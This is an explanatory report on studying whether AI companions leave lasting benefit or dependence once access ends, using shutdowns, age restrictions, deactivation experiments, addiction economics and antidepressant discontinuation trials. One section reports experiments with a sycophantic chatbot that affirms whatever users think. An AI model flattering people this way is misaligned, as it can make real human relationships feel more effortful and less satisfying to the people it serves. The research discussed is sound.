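# Withdrawing an AI companion as a test of lasting benefit or dependence

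## AI companions and the ways people lose them

An AI companion is a conversational AI that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, like one with a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some companies sell software built for this purpose. Replika, launched in 2017, lets users name a character, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a partner, and it keeps a memory of earlier conversations. On Character.AI, people talk to characters created by themselves or other users, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities. Some customization is generally free. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025) reports that extras usually cost 10 to 20 dollars a month, and in Replika these include the status of partner or spouse.

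Many users say that talking to a companion makes them feel better. Whether they would still be better off if the companion disappeared is another matter, and companions do disappear: companies fail, retire models and lock out teenagers. Each such withdrawal, meaning the ending or marked restriction of a user's access, whoever causes it, is a chance to find out. (In everyday speech the word also covers the symptoms of someone coming off a drug. It does not have that sense in what follows.)

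### Which software counts, and who uses it

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, apply the word "companion" to any AI system that provides companionship, whether or not its designer intended it to. ChatGPT can therefore be a companion to some people, an office tool to others, and both to the same person. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users, half of them on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. Users were drawn to both for much the same reasons: personal replies, availability at any hour, and unlimited tolerance. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by the purpose of the relationship, because the two increasingly run on the same underlying software.

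People also drift into companionship with chatbots. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of the chatbot users surveyed picked companionship as their main reason for using one, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words.

The overlap between assistant and companion complicates the study of withdrawal. A company may regard retiring a chatbot model as a routine upgrade, even though some of its customers lose a confidant. Someone who loses ChatGPT may lose help with work and homework as well as a companion, so a drop in mood afterwards has at least two possible causes.

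In a May 2026 survey of American adults, 27% of internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. The survey's report, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), has the same title as the paper just mentioned. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, sampled 4,031 adults, of whom 1,000 qualified and answered the full questionnaire, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

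The 27% is based on a broad definition. Using a chatbot for entertainment was enough to qualify, and 66% of the group had done that. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI for company when lonely, or about one in twenty of all adult internet users, and 9% of the group had used it for romantic chat. General assistants were the most widely used, with 83% of the group having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. The practice looks more common among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion.

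Two of the American survey questions bear directly on lasting benefit. In the group, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI. If they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. The first result describes people's mood just after a conversation, and the second is their guess about the future. Someone could miss a companion badly but be fine within a month, or expect not to miss it and then miss it very much.

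### One story that fits four explanations

Suppose a woman moves to a new city after a divorce and knows almost nobody there. She downloads a companion app, talks to it most evenings, and for a year feels less lonely. Then the company shuts down the app. Over the next week she cries, sleeps badly and feels worse than before she installed it. Did the app do her good?

The companion may have done her lasting good. Perhaps she used those evenings to talk through the divorce, regained some confidence and joined a choir. She still has the choir after the app is gone, and half a year later she is less lonely than she would have been without the companion. A lasting benefit is a gain like this, which remains after access has ended and the first distress has passed.

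Alternatively, the app may have comforted her every evening but changed nothing else in her life. When it closes, the comfort stops, and she returns to where she would have been without it. This is a maintained benefit, a real gain that lasts only while she has access.

A worse possibility is that her evenings with the app replaced evenings with colleagues, who eventually stopped inviting her. Researchers call this displacement. It could leave her lonelier after the app closed than if she had never used it, and she could remain so months later. Dependence means that past use has left a person worse off without the companion than if they had never had one. A person who is upset when the app closes is not necessarily dependent.

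Finally, she may be grieving. People grieve when good relationships end as well as bad ones, and distress or craving that follows a withdrawal and fades with time is an acute reaction. Unlike the other three explanations, grief does not rule out the others. She could grieve whether she keeps a lasting benefit or turns out to be dependent.

Her bad week looks the same in every version. Waiting six months would help, because an acute reaction fades, but it would not settle whether the app had helped her. People who move to a new city tend to make some friends anyway, so even if she is a little less lonely after six months than on the day she installed the app, she may be lonelier than she would have been without it. Knox and colleagues use a similar comparison to define harm. By their definition, people are harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with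 a more responsibly designed one. A test of benefit therefore needs some estimate of how she would have fared without the app, as well as a record of how she felt before and after.

### How access ends

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic list of endings, covering 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a platform ended or altered its users' relationships with a companion. Eleven of these removed the companion outright. In eight of them the whole service closed, and in three a single character or model was removed from a service that continued. In the other 19, users kept the companion in some form. Seven cut the amount of conversation or stored history, five narrowed what users could talk about, four changed the model behind the companion, two closed one way of reaching it, such as the iPhone app, and one removed a feature.

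Companies gave safety or legal reasons for half of the 30 events, commercial reasons for eleven and technical development for five, with some overlap. The reason matters to researchers because it can affect which users lose their companion. When a company runs out of money, all its users lose access on the same day, regardless of how well each was doing. A safety rule may cut off only users whom the company already considers vulnerable.

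The list by Do and colleagues is skewed toward events that upset users. Apart from complete losses of a companion, it includes only events for which they found a documented negative reaction from users, so it omits model updates that nobody minded. It also leaves out people who choose to stop. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how users experience such endings, includes the endings that users choose and distinguishes them from changes that users blame on the platform. Researchers can also end access by asking people to stop or by closing a trial. That gives seven main routes, which differ a good deal in what researchers can learn from them.

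| How access ends | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The service closes for everyone | How people fare after a total loss they did not choose, though no user keeps the companion to serve as a comparison |
| Removed feature | The companion stays but one kind of interaction goes, as when Replika dropped erotic role-play | Which part of the relationship users relied on |
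| Replaced model | New software takes over, as when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Whether users want one particular companion or would settle for another |
| Age restriction | Users below a certain age lose access | How those just under the limit fare beside those just over it |
| Experiment | Researchers pick users by lot and ask them to stop for a set time | What the loss itself does, apart from the kind of person who suffers it |
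| End of a trial | People who received a companion for a study give it up | Whether gains made during the trial survive, in people who may have had little time to grow attached |
| The user's own choice | Someone deletes the app or drifts away | Why people leave, but little about what leaving does to them |

Age restrictions are the newest way people lose AI companions. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits over harm to children. According to guidance from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, the company first limited teenagers to two hours a day, then ended open-ended chat for them on the promised date. Comparing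 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it is useful because the two groups are alike in most other respects, provided the younger ones had not lied about their age.

Legislation can have the same effect across many services at once. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that bars 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human, and requires providers to verify ages (LaCasse, 2026, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes it as a ban on posing as a companion to a child. Some teenagers may therefore still have access to a chatbot but lose it as a companion. Because the law takes effect on a date known in advance, 1 January 2027, researchers can measure teenagers' loneliness before and after it, both in New York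 and in states without such a law.

### Terms that the studies use

The user's own choice is at the bottom of the table because of selection, which means that the people in one group already differed from those in another before the event being studied. One person deletes a companion app because she has met someone, another because the conversations had begun to frighten him. If the first is happy six months later and the second is not, deleting the app need not explain either result. Selection also affects who starts using a companion. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and the researchers warned, in the passage Gault quotes, that loneliness may have led them to AI or resulted from using it. Selection also affects who answers a questionnaire, since people with strong feelings about their companion are more likely to volunteer.

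Random assignment deals with the first two of these problems. Researchers decide at random who keeps the companion and who gives it up. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them is probably due to the loss. People who drop out or secretly keep using the app can still bias the results, and volunteers may not resemble users in general.

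A control group does not undergo the change being studied, so it shows what would have happened anyway. Scientific American describes a trial in which people who had never used a companion used one for three weeks while a control group used word-puzzle apps. Because both groups got a new activity on their phones, novelty alone could not explain a difference between them. In a withdrawal study of this kind, the control group keeps using the companion while the other group stops.

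Researchers usually measure the outcome with a loneliness scale, a short questionnaire whose answers add up to a score. The best known, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, has 20 questions, such as how often a person feels that they lack companionship. Each answer is scored from one to four points, so totals run from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. A short version has three questions and a range of 3 to 9.

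Four points is a much bigger change on the short version than on the long one. To compare results from different scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely values spread around their average. For example, the ChatGPT users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed were 31.7 years old on average, with an SD of 10.7 years. If their ages followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them would be between 21 and 42. The Replika users averaged 39.3 years, with an SD of 13.2. The difference between the averages is 7.6 years, or a little over 0.6 SD when divided by 12, roughly the typical SD of the two groups.

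Loneliness scores work the same way. On a scale with an SD of 10 points, a rise of four points is 0.4 SD. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. This rule can mislead because an average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If average loneliness rises by 0.2 SD after a companion disappears, every user may have become slightly lonelier, or one in ten may have become lonelier by two SDs while the rest did not change.

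## The comparison that separates lasting benefit from dependence

Whether the companion app did the woman in the new city any good depends on how her life after the shutdown compares with how it would have gone had the app stayed open and how it would have gone had she never installed it. Nobody can observe all three outcomes for one person, but researchers can compare the averages of three groups of similar people, measured on the same date so that a hard winter or a recession affects every group alike. K is the average wellbeing of people who keep the companion, L that of people who lose it, and N that of people who never had it.

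### Three groups and the differences between them

The access effect is K − L, which is what users gain from still having the companion, or equally what they give up by losing it. The legacy effect is L − N, the mark that past use leaves on people who no longer have the companion. The total effect is K − N, the gap between current users and people who never started. The access effect and the legacy effect add up to the total effect, because L cancels out:

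(K − L) + (L − N) = K − N

Suppose wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100, people who never had a companion average 50, and current users average 60. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Invented case | K | L | N | Access effect (K − L) | Legacy effect (L − N) | Total effect (K − N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting benefit | 60 | 58 | 50 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Maintained benefit | 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
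| Dependence | 60 | 44 | 50 | 16 | −6 | 10 |
| Displacement | 46 | 50 | 50 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

A survey would find current users equally contented in all of the top three rows, and even a perfect comparison with people who never had a companion would give a total effect of ten points in each. Only L distinguishes these rows. If former users settle at 58, most of the gain has lasted without the companion. If they settle at 50, they are back where they would have been had they never used one, and at 44 they would have been better off never starting.

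In the displacement row, users do worse with the companion than without it, but they return to 50 after losing it because their friends are still there. If those friendships had ended, L might have stayed at 44, as in the dependence row.

Users can also be worse off in both states. If K is 47, L is 44 and N is 50, a user is right that she feels better with the companion than without it, but she would have been better off if she had never used it.

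An error in L distorts two of the three differences, in opposite directions. Suppose former users would settle at 50, but researchers measure them in the first week, when grief has lowered them to 44. The access effect then appears to be 16 instead of 10, and the legacy effect appears to be −6 instead of zero. These numbers match the dependence row, but ordinary grief caused them. Researchers therefore have to measure L after the acute reaction has passed.

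### What a missing group hides

The easiest way to study a shutdown is to question users before and after it. In the example, researchers who did this would find a fall of 2, 10 or 16 points, but they could not tell from its size whether it ended below N. Someone who drops 16 points, from 60 to 44, has kept a lasting benefit if she would have been at 40 without the companion. Someone who drops only 2 points, from 60 to 58, is worse off for having used it if she would otherwise have reached 62. Without a group that keeps the companion, the researchers also could not separate the effect of the shutdown from the effects of anything else that happened in the same months.

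Random assignment solves that last problem. A deactivation experiment, which takes a technology away from existing users for a while, gives a trustworthy estimate of K − L but no estimate of L − N. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so this is not an experiment on companions, but the logic is the same. People were slightly less lonely without AI than with it, as in the displacement row.

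The experiment had no group that had never used AI, so the result can be interpreted in several ways. For example, if K is 46 and L is 50, an N of 50 would mean that the users have recovered completely. An N of 54 would mean that they have regained only half of what they lost by using AI. An N of 44 would mean that AI had left them better off than people who never used it, and that a break from it helped them further. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who do not use AI are becoming scarce, which is a reason to run deactivation experiments. This scarcity will also make N harder to measure.

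Experiments on learning come closer to the full comparison, because researchers can still find students who have had no AI help with a particular task. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students were given one of two mathematics tutors based on GPT-4, or no AI. Students whose tutor worked much like ordinary ChatGPT had practice grades 48% higher than students without AI. After the tutor was removed, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had one. K was above N during practice and L was below N afterwards, which is the pattern of dependence, though in mathematical skill and not in wellbeing. The other tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. No group kept the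 AI for the final test, so the access effect at that point is unknown.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a legacy effect in the opposite direction. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without it. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about 76% of the original gain.

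Different ways of using AI may account for part of the contrast. Bastani and colleagues describe students who used the plain tutor as a crutch, whereas students in the undergraduate experiment most commonly asked AI for explanations. Students who mostly had AI write for them produced better essays with its help but lost that advantage when they wrote alone. These students chose how to use AI, so selection may be part of the explanation. The effects of companions could also depend on how people use them, and the average legacy effect would then hide differences between users. An L of 50 might mean that half of the former users are at 56 and the other half at 44.

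### Why a score from before the companion cannot replace N

When researchers have no group of never-users, comparing people's scores with those from before they started using the app can be misleading, because the scores might have changed without it. Suppose the woman in the new city scored 40 when she installed the app, rose to 60 while using it and settled at 44 after losing it. She ended four points above where she started, but if she would have reached 50 without the app, having used and lost it left her six points worse off.

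People tend to start using AI companions at a low point. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults who had romantic relationships with AI, participants described turning to a companion when they were lonely or under pressure. One did so while her boyfriend was thinking of leaving her. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year and found that feeling less socially connected predicted a later increase in social chatbot use.

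Scores taken at a low point tend to rise on their own. Part of any extreme score comes from something temporary, perhaps a bad week or a gloomy mood on the day of the questionnaire, and that part is usually smaller next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it more than a century ago, when he noticed that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than themselves, and short parents have taller ones. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives blood pressure as an everyday example and warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, researchers can easily mistake the effect for the success of a programme.

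A simple formula gives the expected size of the rebound, provided that scores are equally spread out on both occasions and have a straight-line relationship:

expected later score = average + r × (first score − average)

Here r is the correlation between scores on the two occasions, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place exactly and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. If the population average is 60 and r is 0.5, people who start at 40 will average 60 + 0.5 × (−20) = 50 at the later measurement, a gain of ten points without any help.

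This mistake is familiar in medicine. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* discusses a service that coordinated care for older people, who spent fewer days in hospital after joining than before. The service may have caused the drop, but patients may also have joined just after a health crisis, when their hospital use was bound to fall.

Besides this statistical rebound, some people recover without treatment. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* cites an estimate that 23% of untreated cases of depression remit within three months and 32% within six. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes a meta-analysis in which depression scores fell by 18% among people in the control groups of face-to-face therapy trials. These percentages do not carry over to companion users, because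 some of the people in the control groups may have received ordinary care and depression is not the same as loneliness. But they do suggest that a user's improvement since installing a companion could easily overstate the companion's effect.

Comparing people with their own earlier scores can also make a lasting benefit look like harm. An 85-year-old widower whose friends are dying might start at 55 and sink to 45 if he had never had an AI companion. If he is at 50 after losing one, he has dropped five points from his earlier score, even though the companion left him five points better off than he would have been without it.

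N therefore has to come from people who resemble the users, including in how badly things were going when the users started using a companion. Non-users in general are unsuitable because many never felt lonely enough to want one. The safest source is a group of people who all wanted a companion, some of whom researchers randomly assign to go without.

### How past use could leave people better or worse off

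The benefit of an AI companion lasts only if the user takes something away from the conversations. She might practise putting painful things into words and then find it easier to tell a friend about them, or rehearse a difficult phone call and then make it. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of AI and wellbeing, describes an experiment in which students talked with an AI agent about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who talked about social interactions reported more contact with other people the next day, and two days later they responded faster in conversation with a stranger. In another experiment, people who completed a four-week AI course in social skills felt more socially capable and less anxious than people who had no training. Both systems were coaches meant to improve people's social lives, so a companion that someone talks to for its own sake may teach less.

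Talking to AI can also take the place of talking to a friend. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a personal problem with either a neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever they thought. Afterwards, the sycophantic chatbot's users felt more strongly than the neutral one's that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26 SD). They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but no better understood by other people than users of the neutral one did. If companions work like this, practice at confiding in them may not carry over to confiding in people.

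A legacy of zero can arise simply because the companion's effects last only while the user has access to it. It can also result from a gain and a loss of equal size, for instance when a user has become better at talking about his feelings but has fewer people to talk to.

An AI companion could leave users worse off after it is withdrawn, most obviously by reducing their contact with other people. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and 439 people answered both times. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Chatbots may have displaced human contact, or people who had lost friends for some other reason may have turned to chatbots. The study measured in-person contact only at the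 second survey, so it could not establish which came first.

People may resume the human contact that AI displaced. In the ChatGPT experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks met more people in person than the control group did, and some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. But a companion user who has let friendships lapse for two years may have nobody to ask, and her L could stay low long after she stops missing the companion.

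Someone could also keep all her friends but lose her tolerance for being alone, or for the ordinary difficulties of human company. The evidence for this is indirect. In the three-week experiment, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in how people perceived the company of others. But participants were still using the chatbots when they gave these ratings, so nobody knows whether the lower satisfaction would have lasted after they stopped.

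Outside social life, people do seem to perform worse on a task after AI has helped them with it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants use GPT-5 on fraction problems, then took it away without warning. Those participants solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had the AI.

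That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed many weak participants from the group without AI but hardly any from the group that could copy the AI's answers. When they repeated the experiment with a test of ability beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Former AI users also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could have been chance in the second experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI accustoms people to immediate answers. A companion that replies within seconds at any hour might similarly make it harder to tolerate a friend who takes days to reply, though these experiments tested fraction problems rather than friendship.

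### What the economists' model of addiction adds

Economists have a model in which past use changes the value of present use. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that a person's utility, roughly how well off she is by her own lights, depends on how much of a good she consumes now, c, and on a stock, S, that her past consumption has built up. The stock grows with use and decays at a constant rate δ. Leaving out money spent on speeding up or slowing the decay, the rule is:

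change in S = c − δS

They define a person as potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. This requires past use to raise the marginal utility of present use, so that the larger her stock of past use, the more she gains from consuming a little more. That condition is not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on how fast the stock decays and how heavily she discounts the future.

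In this model, people who keep the companion have both c and S, people who lose it have only S, and people who never had it have neither. As an invented example, suppose wellbeing is 50 + 12c − 3S + 2cS, where c is 1 for a user and 0 for everyone else. A new user has no stock and scores 62. As her stock grows to 2 over the following months, her score falls to 60. If she then loses the companion, her score drops to 44, compared with 50 for someone who never had it.

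These are the numbers from the dependence row, now shown with the changes that led to them. On the first day, the companion lifted her by 12 points, from 50 to 62. Later the access effect is 16 points, although she enjoys the companion slightly less. Becker and Murphy call this declining enjoyment tolerance and expect it of harmful addictions. A user who says her companion matters more to her than ever may be describing a growing access effect, and that effect can grow because L is falling.

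In the model, the strength of an addiction is also separate from its harm. An addiction is harmful if the stock lowers utility and earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Becker and Murphy give jogging and religion as examples of beneficial addictions. A keen jogger with a broken ankle may be miserable for weeks, yet she is healthier than if she had never run. In this report's terms, she has a large access effect and a positive legacy effect. Only a harmful addiction corresponds to dependence, so heavy use alone does not establish dependence.

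Zhang and colleagues found that heavy use among Character.AI users in one year was followed by heavy use in the next. This pattern does not even establish addiction in Becker and Murphy's sense, which requires past use to increase later use. Past use may have had that effect, but a person who is lonely in both years would also use a companion heavily in both.

The model also covers loneliness of that kind. Becker and Murphy argue that divorce, unemployment and bereavement can start an addiction by making the good more valuable when life is worse, and that "people often become addicted precisely because they are unhappy". Taking the good away would make such people even unhappier. Low wellbeing among companion users is therefore weak evidence that companions harm them, and distress after losing a companion is weak evidence that it had done them good overall.

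The most disputed part of the theory is its claim that addicts plan ahead consistently. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a later test using cigarette taxes, found the earlier evidence for this very fragile, though it also found that smokers cut down once a future tax increase had been announced. The comparison of K, L and N relies only on the theory's idea that past use leaves a stock behind, which holds even for people who never plan ahead.

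Because the stock decays, the legacy effect also depends on when researchers measure it. If δ is 0.5 a month in the invented example, half of the six-point deficit disappears in about six weeks. At a tenth of that rate, the first half takes about 14 months to disappear. Six months after the loss, researchers would find a legacy effect of −0.3 points among former users at the faster rate and −4.4 at the slower one.

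## Telling a reaction to the loss from a lasting decline

In the first weeks after users lose an AI companion, their acute reaction can make it seem that the companion harmed them, even if it did them good.

The invented scores from the three-group comparison show how. Current users average 60 and never-users 50, while former users settle at 58 after a lasting benefit, at 50 after a maintained benefit, and at 44 if they have become dependent. Suppose that the loss also takes 12 points off everyone's score at first, and that this reaction then fades. With t as the number of days since the loss, a former user's score is

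settled level − 12 × e^(−t/10)

where e is about 2.718. The reaction halves roughly every seven days.

| Invented case | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 14 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting benefit | 46 | 49 | 55 | 57 | 58 |
| Maintained benefit | 38 | 41 | 47 | 49 | 50 |
| Dependence | 32 | 35 | 41 | 43 | 44 |

On day 3, all three groups score below 50, so researchers who stopped there would conclude that the companion had left everyone worse off, including the people it had helped. Those people pass 50 after about four days and reach 55 by day 14. The measured legacy effect is then positive, but it is five points instead of the full eight. Users with a maintained benefit are at 47 on day 14 and still look slightly dependent.

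Measuring twice after the withdrawal helps to tell a temporary reaction from a lasting decline. A score of 47 on day 14 might belong to someone who is still recovering and will return to 50, or to someone who has already recovered from a milder reaction and will stay at 47. A second measurement on day 60 can distinguish them, because the first person will have reached 50 and the second will still be at 47.

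The speed of the fading is also invented, and the necessary wait depends heavily on it. If the 10 in the formula were 60, a user with a lasting benefit would score 48.5 after two weeks and 50.7 after a month. A month's wait, which is ample at the faster rate, would then be much too short.

### When patients stop a treatment that worked

Doctors have faced the same problem with antidepressants for decades. A patient recovers on a drug, stops taking it and feels terrible. The depression may be returning because the drug had only held it back, or the patient may be reacting to stopping the drug and could feel fine in a month.

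Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues (2005), in *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications in Moderate to Severe Depression*, compared stopping a drug with stopping cognitive therapy, in which patients learn to test the accuracy of their beliefs. They randomly assigned 60 patients to 16 weeks of therapy and 120 to medication, usually paroxetine. About 58% of each group responded, which left 35 therapy patients and 69 medication patients for the second stage.

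The therapy patients then stopped treatment, except for up to three booster sessions over the following year. The researchers randomly divided the medication patients, keeping 34 on the drug and moving 35 to identical-looking placebo pills over four to six weeks. The patients, their psychiatrists and their assessors did not know who was taking the placebo.

Over the next 12 months, 31% of the former therapy patients relapsed, compared with 47% of the patients who stayed on the drug and 76% of those who were switched to a placebo without knowing it. The difference between the former therapy patients and the placebo group was clear, but the groups were so small that the other differences could have been due to chance. The drug's advantage over placebo became clearer when the researchers accounted for patients who had not been taking their pills.

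The drug's benefit seems to depend mostly on continuing to take it, while the therapy's seems to last after treatment ends. The second-year results fit this. Patients who had not relapsed stopped all treatment, and depression returned in 5 of the 20 former therapy patients and 7 of the 14 who had spent the first year on the drug. Dobson, Hollon and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of Behavioral Activation, Cognitive Therapy, and Antidepressant Medication*, likewise found more relapse among patients moved from medication to a placebo than among former therapy patients.

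But the 2005 trial had no group of similar patients who had recovered without treatment. If such patients would also have relapsed at a rate of 76%, taking the drug and then stopping did not change the risk of relapse. If their rate would have been 50%, it raised the risk. Fifteen years later, research comparing the two groups of former patients still had not added this third group, and Hollon (2020), in *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic?*, considered the question unsettled. Therapy may protect people after it ends, or medication may prolong the underlying episode, so that patients are still ill when they stop taking it.

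Hollon's patients had been on medication for only four months when the placebo phase began. The ANTLER trial, which Lewis, Marston and colleagues reported in *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (2021), studied people more like long-standing companion users. It recruited 478 patients from 150 English general practices, all of whom felt well enough to consider stopping. About 70% had taken antidepressants for three years or more. The researchers randomly assigned 238 to stay on their usual dose and 240 to switch to placebo in identical capsules. Most of the placebo group made the switch over two months.

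Within a year, 56% of the patients who stopped the drug relapsed, compared with 39% of those who kept taking it. The difference of 17 percentage points can be attributed to stopping. If the trial had followed only the patients who stopped, stopping would have seemed to cause all of their relapses.

The researchers also tracked symptoms during the year. The table shows how much worse the patients who had stopped were doing than the others from week 12 onward, on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 and on a checklist of 15 symptoms that can follow stopping an antidepressant.

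| Weeks since the start | Extra depression points | Extra symptoms on the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 26 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 39 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 52 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The depression gap was about half a standard deviation at 12 weeks, when most patients who stopped had been completely off the drug for only about a month. At a year it was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, small enough to be due to chance. On these figures alone, patients who stopped seem to have been more depressed for a few months and then recovered.

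Part of the gap may have closed because a reaction faded. But by the end of the year, 39% of the patients assigned to stop had gone back to a prescribed antidepressant, which Lewis and colleagues suggest as a reason the groups no longer differed. A patient who relapsed in the fourth month and resumed treatment might feel well in the twelfth, but her good score would reflect how she feels while taking the drug. Measuring late avoids the acute reaction but includes people who have found a replacement.

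### How a reaction passes for a relapse

Stopping an antidepressant can cause dizziness, nausea, irritability and anxiety. Some of these discontinuation symptoms resemble depression and can be mistaken for relapse. In ANTLER, patients met the definition of relapse if they had been miserable for two weeks and were also sleeping badly, whatever the cause. Hollon and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake by requiring three weeks of raised symptoms during the first month, instead of the usual two.

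Volkmann, Abulikemu and colleagues (2025), in *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, tried to distinguish withdrawal symptoms from depression in 103 recovered patients who had decided to stop taking antidepressants. They measured the two with separate questionnaires, but patients who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.74 a week after stopping. A fifth of the patients had enough symptoms to meet the usual criterion for a discontinuation syndrome before stopping their medication.

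Bodily symptoms were more useful. Ten symptoms, nearly all physical, such as blurred vision and shaking, occurred only in patients who had stopped, but only about a fifth of those patients had any of the ten. Timing helped a little. Discontinuation symptoms peaked around day 22 on average and depressive symptoms around day 28, but a six-day difference between averages is not much help in judging one patient.

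Volkmann and colleagues also asked whether doctors had recorded reactions as relapses. If so, the false relapses should have clustered in the first month, when reactions were worst. But when the researchers excluded patients who relapsed within 30 days, those with more depressive symptoms soon after stopping still had a higher risk of relapse. This is evidence against widespread misdiagnosis, but Volkmann and colleagues do not rule it out, and some reactions last longer than a month.

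Patients who felt worse in the first month were more likely to relapse later. If companion users are similar, those who take the loss hardest may also be more likely to still be doing badly after six months. But early symptoms were a weak predictor for individuals. When the researchers tested a prediction based on early symptoms and a tendency to anxiety on patients from their second clinic, it identified only one of the nine who relapsed.

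### Symptoms after stopping a placebo

Many people report symptoms after stopping a placebo, even though they have lost no active ingredient. In *Double counting, double standards*, Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) defend the results of their meta-analysis, *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (2024). In the meta-analysis, 31% of patients had symptoms after stopping an antidepressant and 17% after stopping a placebo. These percentages come from partly different sets of studies, and within trials that had both groups, the difference was only eight percentage points. In one study that used a symptom checklist, 44% of the people who stopped a placebo ticked at least one symptom.

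Some of these reports probably arise because people expect symptoms, and others are probably ordinary headaches and bad nights. A checklist filled in after the loss of a companion would also pick up both kinds of complaint, so a long list of complaints from former users is hard to interpret without answers from people who did not lose one.

Subtracting the placebo figure can also mislead. Moncrieff and colleagues, in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, object that it treats the symptoms in the two groups as alike, when those caused by a drug are probably more severe. Some patients become so dizzy that they have accidents, but a simple count gives this the same weight as feeling light-headed on the stairs. Researchers who study the loss of a companion should therefore record how severe each symptom is as well as whether it is present.

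Patients may even react before they stop. *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication* tested a recommendation to stop taking antidepressants. Only 4 of the 70 patients advised to stop succeeded, about the same share as in the control group, yet 26% of the advised group relapsed, compared with 13% of the control group. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. If it was real, being off the drug cannot explain it, because almost everyone was still taking it. Companion users who read that their app will close in a month might also feel worse while they still have it, which would make a "before" score from that month too low.

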